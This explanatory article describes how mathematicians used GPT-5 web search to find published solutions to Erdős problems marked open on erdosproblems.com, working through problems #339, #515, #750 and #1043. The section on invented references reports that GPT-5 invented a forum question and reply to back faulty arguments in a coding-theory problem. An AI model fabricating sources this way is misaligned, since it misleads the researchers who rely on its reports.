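# How AI literature search found existing solutions to Erdős problems listed as open

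## The Erdős problems website and what it means by an open problem

Erdős problems are mathematical questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on the website erdosproblems.com and marks each one as open or solved. In the autumn of 2025, mathematicians started using AI language models that can search the web to look for published solutions to the problems marked open. They found many, some of them decades old.

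The searches became news in October 2025, when Bloom publicly corrected an OpenAI claim about ten of the problems. By February 2026, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, and most of that help was "a kind of souped-up literature search". The significance of moving a problem to "solved" depends on what "open" meant before. Mathematicians ordinarily call a problem open if nobody has solved it, but Bloom's site uses the word in a weaker sense.

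### Erdős and his questions

Erdős worked mostly in number theory and in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging finite collections. For years at a time he lived out of a suitcase, stayed with friends, and handed out questions as he went. He put them in papers and in letters to mathematicians around the world, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts, and often promised money for an answer, from $10 or $25 for a minor question to thousands of dollars for one he thought important or hard. He wrote more than 1,500 papers, some of which consist almost entirely of problems. One of these, *Some unsolved problems* (Erdös, 1997), came out of a Cambridge conference for his 80th birthday, and in it he remarks that he has written many such papers.

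Erdős also restated the same question in different ways. Problem #143 on Bloom's site concerns infinite sets of real numbers greater than 1 in which every whole-number multiple of one member is at least 1 away from every other member. Erdős wanted to know whether such a set must be thin. Over the years he asked about several measures of thinness, mentioned another mathematician's unpublished proof of a related fact, and finally offered $500 for two particular versions. For #882, a question about sums that do not divide one another, he reported that a colleague had found a construction of the size he had hoped for, but gave no reference. The site records both histories. Anyone checking whether a problem is still open may therefore have to work out which version Erdős meant, and then look for a proof he mentioned only in passing.

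The problems vary widely in importance. Problem #90, the unit distance problem, dates from 1946 and asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. It was famous in its field and had been the subject of many papers before an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about it in May 2026. However, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. This is a frank admission from Bloom, who has an interest in the reputation of his own collection. Prizes give a rough guide to what Erdős himself thought of a problem, but only about 100 of the problems are known to carry one.

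### The website

An earlier list than Bloom's covers only graph theory. Fan Chung published a survey of Erdős's problems in that field in 1997, and a book on them with Ronald Graham a year later. Her students put the material online in 2010 as *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*. The site has 170 problems and is meant to give each one's history, progress, references and any prize.

Bloom works in arithmetic combinatorics, close to much of Erdős's work, and he found it hard to keep track of which questions had been solved and which had been forgotten. In early 2023 he began a list for his own use. After gathering a couple of hundred problems, he put the list on the web, using code that ChatGPT wrote for him. He hoped, as quoted in Quanta Magazine, that modern methods would clear away many of the obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". So finding old solutions to listed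 problems was part of the purpose from the start.

The best-supported date for the website's launch is spring 2023, though accounts disagree. Alexeev, a regular contributor to the site, says "around May 2023" in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a guest post from December 2025. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* also give 2023. Lecture slides from no later than April 2025, *The problem solving legacy of Paul Erdos*, describe the site as about two years old. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI-led collection of case studies, instead puts the site's creation in early 2024.

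Bloom chooses which problems to list, and he does not aim to include everything Erdős asked. He says in the site's FAQ that a problem qualifies if Erdős put it on a published problem list or offered money for it, and that it should usually make sense and be interesting on its own. A closing "can this be improved?" after a long technical lemma does not count. Some entries are other people's problems that Erdős liked and repeated.

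Each problem has a statement and a number, which is only a label on this site. Bloom often rewrites the statement because he finds the original wordy or hard to follow, and he asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed its content. The statement is followed by remarks on what people have proved so far, references, and thanks to those who sent corrections.

The website shows each problem's status as a coloured label. Most unsolved problems are labelled "open", but there are finer grades, which Huschenbeth (2026) reviewed in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* when a project needed to decide what to count. "Open" is red, as are "verifiable" and "falsifiable", which mark questions that a single finite example or counterexample could settle. The other labels are green and count as solved. A problem with several parts can stay red after one part is answered. For example, three mathematicians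 proved one of the two $500 versions of #143 in 2025, but the entry was still labelled "open" that December.

In August 2025, at the suggestion of colleagues, Bloom added a comment function, again with code from ChatGPT. Every problem now had a discussion thread where readers could post a partial result, a reference or a doubt about the wording. Most threads were quiet, but a community formed quickly. That autumn Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics ten years earlier, posted an argument about #1102. Within hours he was defending it against Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the best-known living mathematicians, who came to accept it. The threads also gave anyone who later found an old paper an obvious place to report it.

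The collection has kept growing. *You won't remember all my Erdős problems* (escabeche, 2024), a post on the community weblog MetaFilter, gives an early count. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems) gives a recent one, taken from the public database that Bloom and Tao maintain.

| Date | Problems | Solved | Open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2024 | 589 | 159 | 430 | escabeche |
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 | Bubeck and colleagues |
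| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 | Feng and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 | Epoch AI |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 | Willems |

These totals are a poor measure of how much mathematics people have done. Bloom kept adding problems, including many that already had solutions when he entered them, so the solved total can rise without any problem changing status. The open total rose for nearly two years even though people were closing problems during that time.

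### What "open" records

Each open problem on Erdős Problems carries a disclaimer that its status reflects the current belief of the site's owner and that "there may be literature on this problem that I am unaware of". In the site's list of frequently asked questions, Bloom says that the database is not up to date and tells readers not to assume that a problem listed as unsolved is in fact unsolved.

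The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who wrote the Erdős sections of the OpenAI-led collection, say that "open" on the site roughly means, in practice, that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. This is their estimate, not a rule of the site, and it doesn't specify how long or how expertly the person searched. That hardly matters for a famous problem like #90, because mathematicians in the field would have heard about a solution. But a failed search is fairly weak evidence that no solution has been published when Erdős asked the question only once, in the middle of a long paper.

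Sawhney had learned this from experience. As a graduate student, he spent some time on the question now numbered #490 and brought it up at an informal meeting with other students as a beautiful problem. It concerns two sets *A* and *B* of whole numbers between 1 and *N* for which the products *ab*, with *a* from *A* and *b* from *B*, are all different. Erdős asked whether |*A*|·|*B*|, the product of their sizes, is always at most a constant times *N*²/log *N*.

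A simple example shows that the proposed bound cannot be replaced by one with a smaller order of growth. Let *A* be all the numbers up to *N*/2 and *B* all the primes between *N*/2 and *N*. If *ab* = *a*′*b*′, the prime *b* divides *a*′ or *b*′. It cannot divide *a*′, which is smaller than *b*, so it divides *b*′. Since *b*′ is also prime, *b* = *b*′ and *a* = *a*′, so all the products are different. *A* has about *N*/2 members and *B* about *N*/(2 log *N*), so the product of their sizes is about *N*²/(4 log *N*), which matches the proposed bound up to a constant factor.

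The answer to Erdős's question is yes, and Endre Szemerédi published the proof in 1976. Sawhney eventually found it in a paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős". Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, so the title does little to identify this one. Szemerédi (1973) has the same title but deals with a different question, about the differences between members of a set. Searching for the site's problem number would not find the 1976 paper either, because the numbering did not yet exist.

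Erdős himself announced the result in one of his problem surveys and called the proof surprisingly simple. Erdös and Szemerédi (1976) then gave another simple proof, in a paper mainly about a more general case in which products may coincide a limited number of times. Someone who already knew that Szemerédi had solved the problem could have found the proof in an afternoon, but Sawhney knew only the problem's statement.

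### Old solutions before the AI searches

Readers of the site were finding existing solutions well before anyone used a language model to look for them. Quanta Magazine counted 111 problems whose status changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month. Some had new proofs, but in other cases someone had rediscovered or verified a solution that was years old. The count does not separate these cases from new proofs, so there is no firm pre-AI rate of rediscovery to compare with later figures.

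Sometimes the published theorem did not mention the problem, so the reader had to notice the connection. One example appears in a September 2025 copy of Erdős Problems. The problem concerns graphs (networks of points joined by lines) that need infinitely many colours if joined points must differ in colour. It asks whether the lengths of the closed loops in such a graph must include infinitely many powers of 2. Zach Hunter, a frequent contributor, saw that a 2020 theorem of Liu and Montgomery was enough to answer this.

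His argument is short. For infinitely many *r*, the infinite graph contains a finite piece that needs exactly *r* colours. That piece contains a smaller one in which every point has at least *r* − 1 neighbours. By Liu and Montgomery's theorem, this smaller piece has loops of every even length from (log ℓ)⁸ up to ℓ, where ℓ grows almost as fast as *r*. When *r* is large, that range is wide enough to include a power of 2. The bottom of the range also rises as *r* grows, so new powers keep appearing. Every step before Liu and Montgomery's theorem is standard, and the main work was recognising that their paper, which addressed a different question, also settled this one.

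People also missed existing solutions. Shortly after the comment function opened, Tao solved #987 and wrote his proof in a form that a computer could check. Alexeev reports that Tao did not know Erdős had already solved it.

### Language models, deep research and Lean

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it. With web search switched on, it can also query a search engine, read the pages or papers it finds, and use them in its answer. A mathematician can therefore give it the statement of a problem instead of guessing which keywords an unknown author used.

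Several companies offer a longer version of this called "deep research". The model works for several minutes or more, running many searches and using what it finds in each to choose the next, then returns a written report with references. The user still has to open the references and check that they prove the report's claims.

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can check each step. Bloom and a colleague, Bhavik Mehta, took from January to July 2022 to translate Bloom's solution of #47 into Lean. Alexeev found that by the end of 2025, AI tools could do this sort of work in hours. A successful check establishes that the proof is correct for the statement as typed. Feng and colleagues point out that it cannot show that Erdős meant that statement, or that the proof is new. For example, Tao's proof of #987 was correct and checked in Lean, but Erdős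 had already solved the problem.

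## September and October 2025: GPT-5 searches for a solution to every problem listed as open

The earliest recorded cases of a language model pointing to a published solution are #1008, on 29 September 2025, and #737, a day later. Bubeck and colleagues mention both in a footnote acknowledging that other people were searching in the same way. It links to the two discussion threads but gives no names. Sawhney and Sellke's much larger search in October started from a different problem, #339.

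### One screenshot of #339

Sawhney was looking through Bloom's site one evening that October when he thought #339 seemed too straightforward to still be open. He told Scientific American that several listed problems had looked "too approachable" before, and that with enough Googling he would eventually find a solution. He had recently begun using ChatGPT to search the literature, so this time he gave it the problem.

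The problem is about making whole numbers by adding members of a given set. In *On bases with an exact order*, Erdős and Graham (1980) call a set *A* of whole numbers a basis of order *r* if *r* is the smallest number such that every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most *r* members of *A*, with repeats allowed. The square numbers, for example, are a basis of order 4, because every positive whole number is a sum of at most four squares and infinitely many numbers need all four.

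If *A* is a basis of order *r*, the question in Problem #339 is whether the sums of exactly *r* different members of *A* must have positive lower density.

A set's lower density is the lowest value that its share of the numbers from 1 to *N* keeps coming close to as *N* grows. The even numbers have lower density 1/2. The squares have lower density 0, because only about √*N* of the first *N* numbers are squares. For some sets the share never settles on one value. About 91% of the numbers up to 9,999 have an even number of digits, but only about 9% of the numbers up to 99,999 do, and the share keeps rising and falling between these levels. This set has lower density 1/11, and its upper density, the highest such value, is 10/11. A set has positive lower density if its share eventually stays above some fixed number greater than zero.

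A small example, a case of one due to Bateman, shows what the ban on repetition can do. Let *A* consist of 1 and all the multiples of 3, so that *A* = {1, 3, 6, 9, 12, …}. This is a basis of order 3:

- A multiple of 3 is already a member.
- A number that leaves remainder 1 on division by 3 is a multiple of 3 plus 1.
- A number that leaves remainder 2 is a multiple of 3 plus 1 plus 1.

The last kind of sum has to use 1 twice, because 1 is the only member that isn't a multiple of 3. Without repetition, a third of all numbers therefore can't be formed. Three different multiples of 3 can still add up to any multiple of 3 from 18 on, and 1 plus two different multiples of 3 can give any number with remainder 1 from 10 on. The sums of exactly three different members therefore have lower density 2/3, so the answer to #339 is yes for this basis. Erdős and Graham asked whether the lower density could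 be zero for some other basis.

For bases of order 2, a short argument rules this out. An odd number cannot be the sum of two equal whole numbers, so every large odd number is either a member of *A* or a sum of two different members. There are about *N*/2 odd numbers up to *N*, so at least one of these two groups contains about *N*/4 of them. If that group is the sums, the proof is done. If it is *A* itself, adding the smallest member of *A* to each of the others gives about *N*/4 sums of two different members, none much larger than *N*. Either way, the share cannot fall much below a quarter when *N* is large. The argument fails for three terms because a sum with a repeated term can be odd, as in 5 + 5 + 1.

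Norbert Hegyvári, François Hennecart and Alain Plagne proved in 2003 that the answer is yes for every order. Their paper, "A proof of two Erdős' conjectures on restricted addition and further results", appeared in the *Journal für die reine und angewandte Mathematik*. *Problem #339*, a January 2026 copy of the site's entry, also credits them with answering a companion question. If we assume only that the sums of *r* members, with repetition allowed, have positive upper density, then the sums of *r* different members do too.

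In *Answer to a Question by Burr and Erdős on Restricted Addition*, Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne asked whether the gaps between consecutive sums of different members must stay below some fixed length, and for every order from 3 upwards they constructed a basis that leaves longer and longer gaps between these sums. Bounded gaps would have implied the 2003 theorem, since a set with at least one member in every stretch of, say, 50 numbers has lower density at least 1/50. By that theorem, the sums still make up a positive share of all numbers.

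### How hard the paper was to find

Bloom had taken #339 from a 1980 survey by Erdős and Graham. According to Sawhney and Sellke's account in Bubeck and colleagues, the survey is about 100 pages long, lists many other problems, and has roughly 700 citations. They think a person would have needed an extremely long time to work out which of the citing papers bear on #339. People had already been discussing the problem in the site's thread. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro, a version of the model that spends longer on each question, only a screenshot of the problem's page. The model found the solution on the first query.

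The obstacle to keyword search was terminology. The statement of #339 refers to sums of "distinct elements", but specialists call this "restricted addition", and that phrase is in the titles of both papers by Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne. Someone who knew or guessed the phrase would have had a good chance of finding the papers with an ordinary search engine.

A reader could also have reached the solution by a much shorter chain of citations than the one through the 1980 survey. While the site still listed #339 as open, its entry for #338 already cited the later paper on gaps. On the second page of that paper, Hegyvári and colleagues state that their 2003 paper proved the result on lower density, "as it was conjectured" by Erdős and Graham. A reader who followed the citation from #338 could have settled #339 in minutes. The 23-hour figure is therefore the time a search takes without any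 idea where to look, and GPT-5 mostly saved Sawhney the work of deciding which paper to open.

### From one problem to the whole list

Sawhney took the result to Mark Sellke, who had recently gone on leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI. The two asked GPT-5 the same question about every problem the site listed as open. The site still listed 685 problems as open on 31 October, so the search covered roughly 700.

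For each problem, Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to its page or a screenshot of it. They told the model to search the internet for a solution or, failing that, for partial progress significant enough to mention on the site. Bubeck and colleagues describe the prompts as "completely problem agnostic", meaning that they contained nothing specific to the problem, such as search terms, a field or a likely author. Nobody had to study a problem before asking about it, so it was practical to run the search on hundreds of them. The generic prompts also mean that Sawhney and Sellke were not steering the model towards papers they already knew.

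The prompt also told GPT-5 to look for a solution despite the word "open" on the page. Without that instruction, a model that reads the page might just repeat the label. Sawhney and Sellke do not report trying the prompt without it, so how much it helped is unknown. There is some indirect evidence that it matters. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends who began using GPT-5.2 to write proofs for Erdős problems that December, told Quanta Magazine that the model made little progress if they said the answer was unknown. Writing a proof is a different task from finding one, but in both cases the model may stop early if its input suggests there is nothing to find.

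Sawhney and Sellke sent some queries through the ordinary ChatGPT website. They sent the rest through OpenAI's internal tools and its programming interface, which lets software submit questions automatically, so they could run many queries in parallel. An OpenAI researcher who announced the results in October said there were thousands of queries, which works out to at least about three per problem.

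That is too many answers for two people to read closely, so they had GPT-5 filter the responses as well. They document this step the least, and do not say what criteria the filter used, how many answers it rejected, or whether anyone checked a sample of the rejects. If GPT-5 found a paper that solved a problem but the filter rejected the answer, the problem would have stayed on the open list.

In the last step, people opened the references and checked the mathematics. Sawhney and Sellke found the references generally accurate and easy to verify, though a few took more work. For #1043, for example, GPT-5 had to translate and explain a German paper before they could check the proof.

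Sawhney and Sellke expect that anyone could have obtained similar results for a single problem without OpenAI's internal tools, by using the ChatGPT website as Sawhney had done with #339. Automation let them try every problem on the list, including the many that no one had a particular reason to think were already solved.

### What the search found

Bubeck and colleagues report the results as follows.

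| Result | Number | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Published solution located | 10 | #223, #339, #494, #515, #621, #822, #883 (second part), #903, #1043, #1079 |
| Noteworthy partial progress located | 10 | #32, #167, #188, #750, #788, #811, #827, #829, #1011, #1017 |
| Misprint in the statement corrected | 1 | #1041 |

The ten solutions include Sawhney's first find, for #339, so the full search added nine. The solution to #883 covers only the second of the problem's two parts.

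The October announcement gave the same ten solutions but claimed partial progress on eleven other problems, including #1041. In the full account, published on 20 November, Sawhney and Sellke listed #1041 separately because GPT-5's contribution was a correction to the wording on the site. Both versions cover 21 problems. Scientific American still used the older figure of eleven partial solutions in February 2026.

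"Partial progress" covers different kinds of results. For #827, according to the October announcement, Erdős's original paper contained an error, and GPT-5 found later work in which Martínez and Roldán-Pensado explain the error and repair the argument. This is valuable to anyone who might otherwise build on the faulty proof, but it doesn't change the problem's status.

The project also produced a proof for #848, which should not count as a search result because the problem really was unsolved. Sawhney completed the proof using an idea from GPT-5 and suggestions that three people had posted earlier on the site.

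GPT-5 found published solutions to ten of about 700 problems listed as open, or roughly one in 70. This is a minimum for the share that had already been solved in the literature. Sawhney and Sellke had no way to know how many solutions existed, so they could not say what fraction GPT-5 had found. They also did not test it on problems with known but obscure solutions, which would have given some idea of how often it misses one.

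Before this, five or six problems changed status each month. Sawhney and Sellke found nearly two months' worth of solutions within a few weeks, but no one should have expected that rate to continue, because a single pass over a list collects the easiest finds first.

### Searching with a statement instead of keywords

Sawhney and Sellke think the main advantage of GPT-5 over keyword search and citation chasing is that a user can enter the problem statement itself. This matters most when the solution is in another field or its author used different terms for the same thing.

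An experiment from late August 2025, a month before the first recorded find on Bloom's site, shows how this can work. Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, describes it in another section of the paper by Bubeck and colleagues. He and his co-authors had just proved a theorem about convex sets of points with positive coordinates. It says that one can always pick a limited number of points from such a set so that every other point is at most 32 times as large as a single chosen point in every coordinate. The number of chosen points depends only on the number of coordinates. They needed the result for a problem in statistics and wanted to know where else it might apply.

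The paper was not yet public, so GPT-5 could not have found it or anything that cited it. Zhivotovskiy gave the model the theorem and asked for similar results in other areas. After about eight minutes it replied that his covers were essentially the same as "approximate Pareto sets", which researchers use in optimisation problems with several competing goals. An approximate Pareto set is a short list of options. For any achievable option, the list contains one that is at least nearly as good on every goal. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis published the central paper on the subject in 2000.

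Zhivotovskiy writes that the connection looked irrelevant at first, and that a reader could have thought the model had made it up. He had to work through the proof in the 2000 paper before he saw that it could be restated in his own terms. He and his co-authors then extended their theorem to improve on the older bounds in the convex case. A keyword search would probably not have linked the two papers, because they describe the same idea in different vocabularies. But it still took an expert some effort to confirm the match.

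Neither Zhivotovskiy's experiment nor the Erdős search was a controlled comparison. For the Erdős search, that would have meant giving a group of mathematicians the same 700 problems and the same number of hours with an ordinary search engine. The closest thing to a baseline is the "open" label, which Sawhney and Sellke say usually means at least one professional had searched and found nothing. If they are right, GPT-5 succeeded ten times where a person had failed, though some of those people may not have tried for long.

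### Invented references

Language models sometimes make up papers, or attribute results to papers that do not contain them. Sawhney and Sellke saw no instance of this among the solutions that GPT-5 offered them, but they noticed that it was sometimes too enthusiastic about partial progress. Their prompt perhaps encouraged this, because it invited GPT-5 to offer "significant" progress even when it had no solution. Deciding whether progress is significant takes more judgement than deciding whether a paper solves a problem, which a mathematician can usually check.

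Their observation covers only the answers they read, after GPT-5 had filtered out the others. It is good evidence that a reference returned by this search was probably genuine. It is weaker evidence about what GPT-5 produced before filtering, and it does not extend to other uses of the model.

Another case in the same collection went badly. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 for the minimum number of checks that a certain kind of code needs, a problem in coding theory. GPT-5 quickly found a correct upper bound, then gave a series of faulty arguments that the bound was the best possible. To support this claim, it cited a question that one of the two had supposedly posted on an online forum for theoretical computer scientists, and a reply that gave the same answer. Guruswami and Gopalan had asked for a mathematical answer rather than a reference, and GPT-5 had invented both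 the question and the reply.

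## How three old papers were recognised as solutions

Sawhney and Sellke describe three of their October finds, #515, #750 and #1043, in enough detail for a reader to follow the mathematics from question to paper. The papers date from 1984, 1982 and 1961, and none of them states Erdős's question and then answers it. For #515, the reader has to recognise the question as a special case of a theorem about a different kind of function. The answer to #750 follows from the paper by a short deduction. The answer to #1043 is in a single sentence between two theorems, and it relies on an earlier paper in German.

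Bubeck and colleagues write that GPT-5 had to read each paper in detail and "apply a genuine understanding of mathematics" to identify it as a solution. One way to judge this strong claim is to see how much mathematics was needed to connect each question to the paper that answered it.

### #515: one path for every exponent

Problem #515 is about entire functions, which are functions of a complex number *z* that a single power series describes everywhere in the plane. Polynomials are entire, and so are e^*z* and sin *z*. Let *f* be an entire function that is not a polynomial. Is there a path running off to infinity along which the integral

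∫ |*f*(*z*)|^(−λ) |d*z*|

is finite for every positive number λ? The symbol |d*z*| means arc length, so the integral adds up |*f*|^(−λ) along the path. Since the path is infinitely long, the total can only be finite if |*f*| becomes large fast enough.

For e^*z* the positive real axis works, because |*f*| = e^*x* there and the integral from 0 onwards is 1/λ, which is finite for every λ. The imaginary axis doesn't work, because |e^*z*| equals 1 everywhere on it. Polynomials are excluded because they grow too slowly. If *f* has degree *d*, then |*f*| grows like |*z*|^*d*, and the integral is infinite along every path when λ is 1/*d* or less. Small values of λ are generally the difficult ones, since |*f*|^(−λ) then shrinks slowly even where |*f*| is large.

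Erdős put the question in a list of unsolved problems published in 1961, straight after a theorem that Huber had proved in 1957. Huber showed that every λ has a path that makes the integral finite, though the path may depend on λ. Erdős asked for one path that works for every λ.

The solution is in a 1984 paper. Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman, in *On the growth of subharmonic functions along paths*, proved a theorem about functions *u* that take real values on the plane and are subharmonic. This means that the value of *u* at the centre of any circle is at most its average around the circle. (Bubeck and colleagues print the inequality the wrong way round, but their argument doesn't depend on the slip.)

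If *f* is entire, log |*f*| is subharmonic, so its value at the centre of a circle is at most its average around the circle. The two are equal when *f* has no zeros inside the circle, and every zero inside raises the average above the central value. For example, when *f*(*z*) = *z*, the value at 0 is −∞, while the average around a circle of radius *r* centred there is log *r*.

Lewis and colleagues assume that the maximum of *u* on the circle |*z*| = *r* eventually exceeds every multiple of log *r*. They prove that there is then a single path along which the integral of e^(−λ*u*) is finite for every positive λ.

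To apply this to #515, take *u* = log |*f*|. Bubeck and colleagues describe the theorem in terms of e^(−*F*), and with *F* = λ log |*f*| this becomes

e^(−*F*) = e^(−λ log |*f*|) = |*f*|^(−λ),

which is the quantity Erdős wanted to integrate. The growth condition also matches. For a polynomial of degree *d*, the maximum of log |*f*| grows like *d* log *r*, and for any other entire function it outgrows every multiple of log *r*. The condition therefore excludes polynomials and nothing else, just as the question does.

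The substitution settles the problem only because Lewis and colleagues build their path without using λ. The function *F* is different for each λ, so a theorem that supplied a path for one *F* at a time would only give Huber's result again.

They build it in pieces:

1. They start at a point *a*₁ where *u* is positive, and take the surrounding region where *u* stays below *q* times *u*(*a*₁), for a fixed number *q* a little above 1.
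2. They find a curve from *a*₁ to a point *a*₂ on the edge of that region. Its length is at most a fixed multiple of the distance from *a*₁ to the edge, and along it *u* never drops below a fixed fraction δ of *u*(*a*₁).
3. At *a*₂ the value of *u* is at least *q* times what it was at *a*₁. They repeat the construction from *a*₂, then from *a*₃, and so on.

The values *u*(*a*₁), *u*(*a*₂), *u*(*a*₃), … therefore grow at least geometrically. The pieces may get longer too, but only at a limited rate, because *u* outgrows every multiple of log |*z*| and so the edge of each region can't be too far away. For any small positive η, the *k*th piece has length at most a constant times *C*^*k* e^(η*u*(*a*ₖ)) for all large enough *k*, where *C* is fixed.

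The argument uses λ only from this point on. On piece *k*, the quantity e^(−λ*u*) is at most e^(−λδ*u*(*a*ₖ)). Multiplying by the length and choosing η = λδ/2 shows that the piece adds at most a constant times *C*^*k* e^(−λδ*u*(*a*ₖ)/2) to the integral. Since *u*(*a*ₖ) grows geometrically, these amounts shrink so fast that their sum is finite. A smaller λ needs a smaller η, so the estimate starts to hold further along the path, but the path is the same.

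Sawhney and Sellke also had to check whether the theorem allows subharmonic functions to take the value −∞, as log |*f*| does wherever *f* is zero. If it allowed only finite values, it would apply directly to e^*z*, which has no zeros, but not to sin *z*, which is zero at every multiple of π. Definitions of "subharmonic" vary slightly, and the 1984 paper doesn't state which one it uses. GPT-5 helped by pointing to the passages that make the meaning clear.

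The 1984 paper leaves little doubt that its theorem applies to log |*f*|. Lewis and colleagues remark that *u* may not be continuous and explain why their method still works. On the second page, just after stating the theorem, they name *u* = log |*f*| as a special case, which Zhang had proved in 1977 for functions of finite order. These are the functions for which log |*f*| grows no faster than some power of |*z*|, and they include sin *z*. Zhang had therefore already answered Erdős's question for a large class of functions.

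The argument would also work under a narrower definition that required subharmonic functions to be continuous. One could replace log |*f*| by 0 wherever it is negative, which gives a continuous subharmonic function with the same growth. Lewis and colleagues also prove that *u* tends to infinity along their path, so far enough out the altered function equals log |*f*|, and that part of the path answers the question.

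Finding the paper was the harder task. Its title and main theorem are about subharmonic functions, and according to Bubeck and colleagues it mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. Lewis and colleagues credit the question to Walter Hayman, who included it in his 1967 book *Research Problems in Function Theory*. A search for later work on a problem of Erdős would have missed a paper presented as a solution to a problem of Hayman's.

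Hayman's collection did record the answer. The 256-page *Research Problems in Function Theory (New Edition)* (2018) follows each problem with an update on what people have proved since. After finding the 1984 paper, GPT-5 also found this survey, and Bubeck and colleagues report that page 27 connects the paper to the question in #515. The survey is useful confirmation because it shows that specialists had made the link years before any language model did.

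The survey would also have been a sensible place for a person to look, because it contains at least two other questions from the same part of Erdős's 1961 list, under his name and with their solutions. In Problem 2.30, Erdős asks for an entire function whose derivatives vanish on prescribed sets of points, and Barth and Schneider constructed such functions. Problem 2.41 is about how long a path to infinity must be for |*f*| to grow without limit along it.

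Sawhney and Sellke do not describe how GPT-5 found the 1984 paper. It may have connected the theorem to #515 unaided, or it may have found another text that already made the connection. An ordinary search for the wording of #515 would probably have missed the paper. After GPT-5 found it, Sawhney and Sellke checked that the theorem implied what Erdős had asked.

### #750: from two-sided pieces to independent sets

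Problem #750 concerns graphs that need infinitely many colours if joined points must differ in colour. An independent set is a set of points, no two of which are joined. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 750* states the question for a given function *f*(*m*) that tends to infinity, perhaps very slowly. Is there a graph needing infinitely many colours in which every *m* points include an independent set of size at least *m*/2 − *f*(*m*)?

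The number *m*/2 comes from bipartite graphs, whose points split into two sides with every line running from one side to the other. No line joins two points on the same side, so the larger side is an independent set with at least half the points. A bipartite graph needs only two colours. Erdős was asking how closely every finite part of a graph can resemble a bipartite graph when the whole graph needs infinitely many colours.

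Some shortfall below *m*/2 is unavoidable. A graph that is not bipartite contains a closed loop with an odd number of points, and an independent set can include at most *k* of the 2*k* + 1 points on such a loop. If a graph needs infinitely many colours, it still does after we remove the finitely many points of one odd loop, so it must contain another odd loop separate from the first. Repeating this step gives *t* separate odd loops, for any *t*. If these loops have *m* points in all, an independent set among them has at most (*m* − *t*)/2 members, a shortfall of *t*/2. No fixed shortfall is enough for every *t*, so *f* has to grow. Erdős wanted to know whether any rate of growth is enough, however slow.

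GPT-5 found a partial answer to #750 in a 1982 paper by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi. For any fixed ε greater than 0, they constructed a graph that needs infinitely many colours and in which every *m* points include at least (1 − ε)*m* that form a bipartite graph. Their theorem gives large bipartite subgraphs, whereas #750 asks for large independent sets.

To get from one to the other, take the larger side of the bipartite piece. It contains at least half of the piece's points, which is

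½ × (1 − ε)*m* = (½ − ε/2)*m*.

With ε = 0.1, for instance, any 1,000 points of the graph include 900 that form a bipartite graph, whose larger side is an independent set of at least 450 points. The version that Bubeck and colleagues discuss, which they trace to a 1969 paper by Erdős, requires an independent set of (½ − ε)*m* points, so this is slightly more than enough.

GPT-5 made this deduction unprompted during the search. Sawhney and Sellke call it easy and say that, to their knowledge, it came from the model's own reasoning. As they point out, an older web search could not have supplied the missing step, though a mathematician who had found the 1982 paper would have seen it in a moment. A person then mainly had to check that the theorem in the paper matched GPT-5's description.

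The partial result had been less completely forgotten than the solution to #515. According to Google DeepMind's entry, when Erdős asked the question in 1994, he was generalising a result already proved for *f*(*m*) = ε*m*. He therefore knew that independent sets of size (½ − ε)*m* were possible. GPT-5 found a reference for a result Erdős had treated as known, along with the argument needed to use it.

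The 1982 theorem solved only part of the problem. A shortfall of ε*m* is a fixed percentage of the points, but Erdős also asked about shortfalls of log *m* or less. At *m* = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees an independent set of 495,000 points, 5,000 below half, whereas a shortfall of log *m* would be about 14.

The same deduction connects #750 to a question that looks different, which Fan Chung's site on Erdős's graph problems lists as *Almost-bipartite graphs with infinite chromatic number*, with a $250 prize. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi asked in 1982 whether a graph can need infinitely many colours even if the subgraph on any *n* of its points can be made bipartite by deleting at most *f*(*n*) lines, where *f* again grows as slowly as one likes.

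A positive answer to the $250 question would settle #750 in full. Instead of deleting each of those lines, we can remove one of the points it joins. At least *n* − *f*(*n*) points remain, and they form a bipartite graph. Its larger side is an independent set of at least *n*/2 − *f*(*n*)/2 points, which is more than #750 requires.

### #1043: a star in a side remark

A polynomial is monic if its highest power of *z* has coefficient 1. For a monic polynomial *f*, let *E* be the set of points in the plane where |*f*(*z*)| ≤ 1. In their 1958 paper *Metric Properties of Polynomials*, Erdős, Herzog and Piranian studied the length, area and shape of such sets and left many questions open. One of them, which became #1043, was whether there is always a line on which the perpendicular projection of *E* (its shadow) has length at most 2.

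For *f*(*z*) = *z*^*n*, the set *E* is a disc of radius 1, and its shadow has length exactly 2 on every line. Christian Pommerenke found that for some polynomials the shadow is longer than 2 on every line. There had been some reason to expect otherwise, because Pólya had shown that the area of *E* is never more than π, the area of the disc of radius 1.

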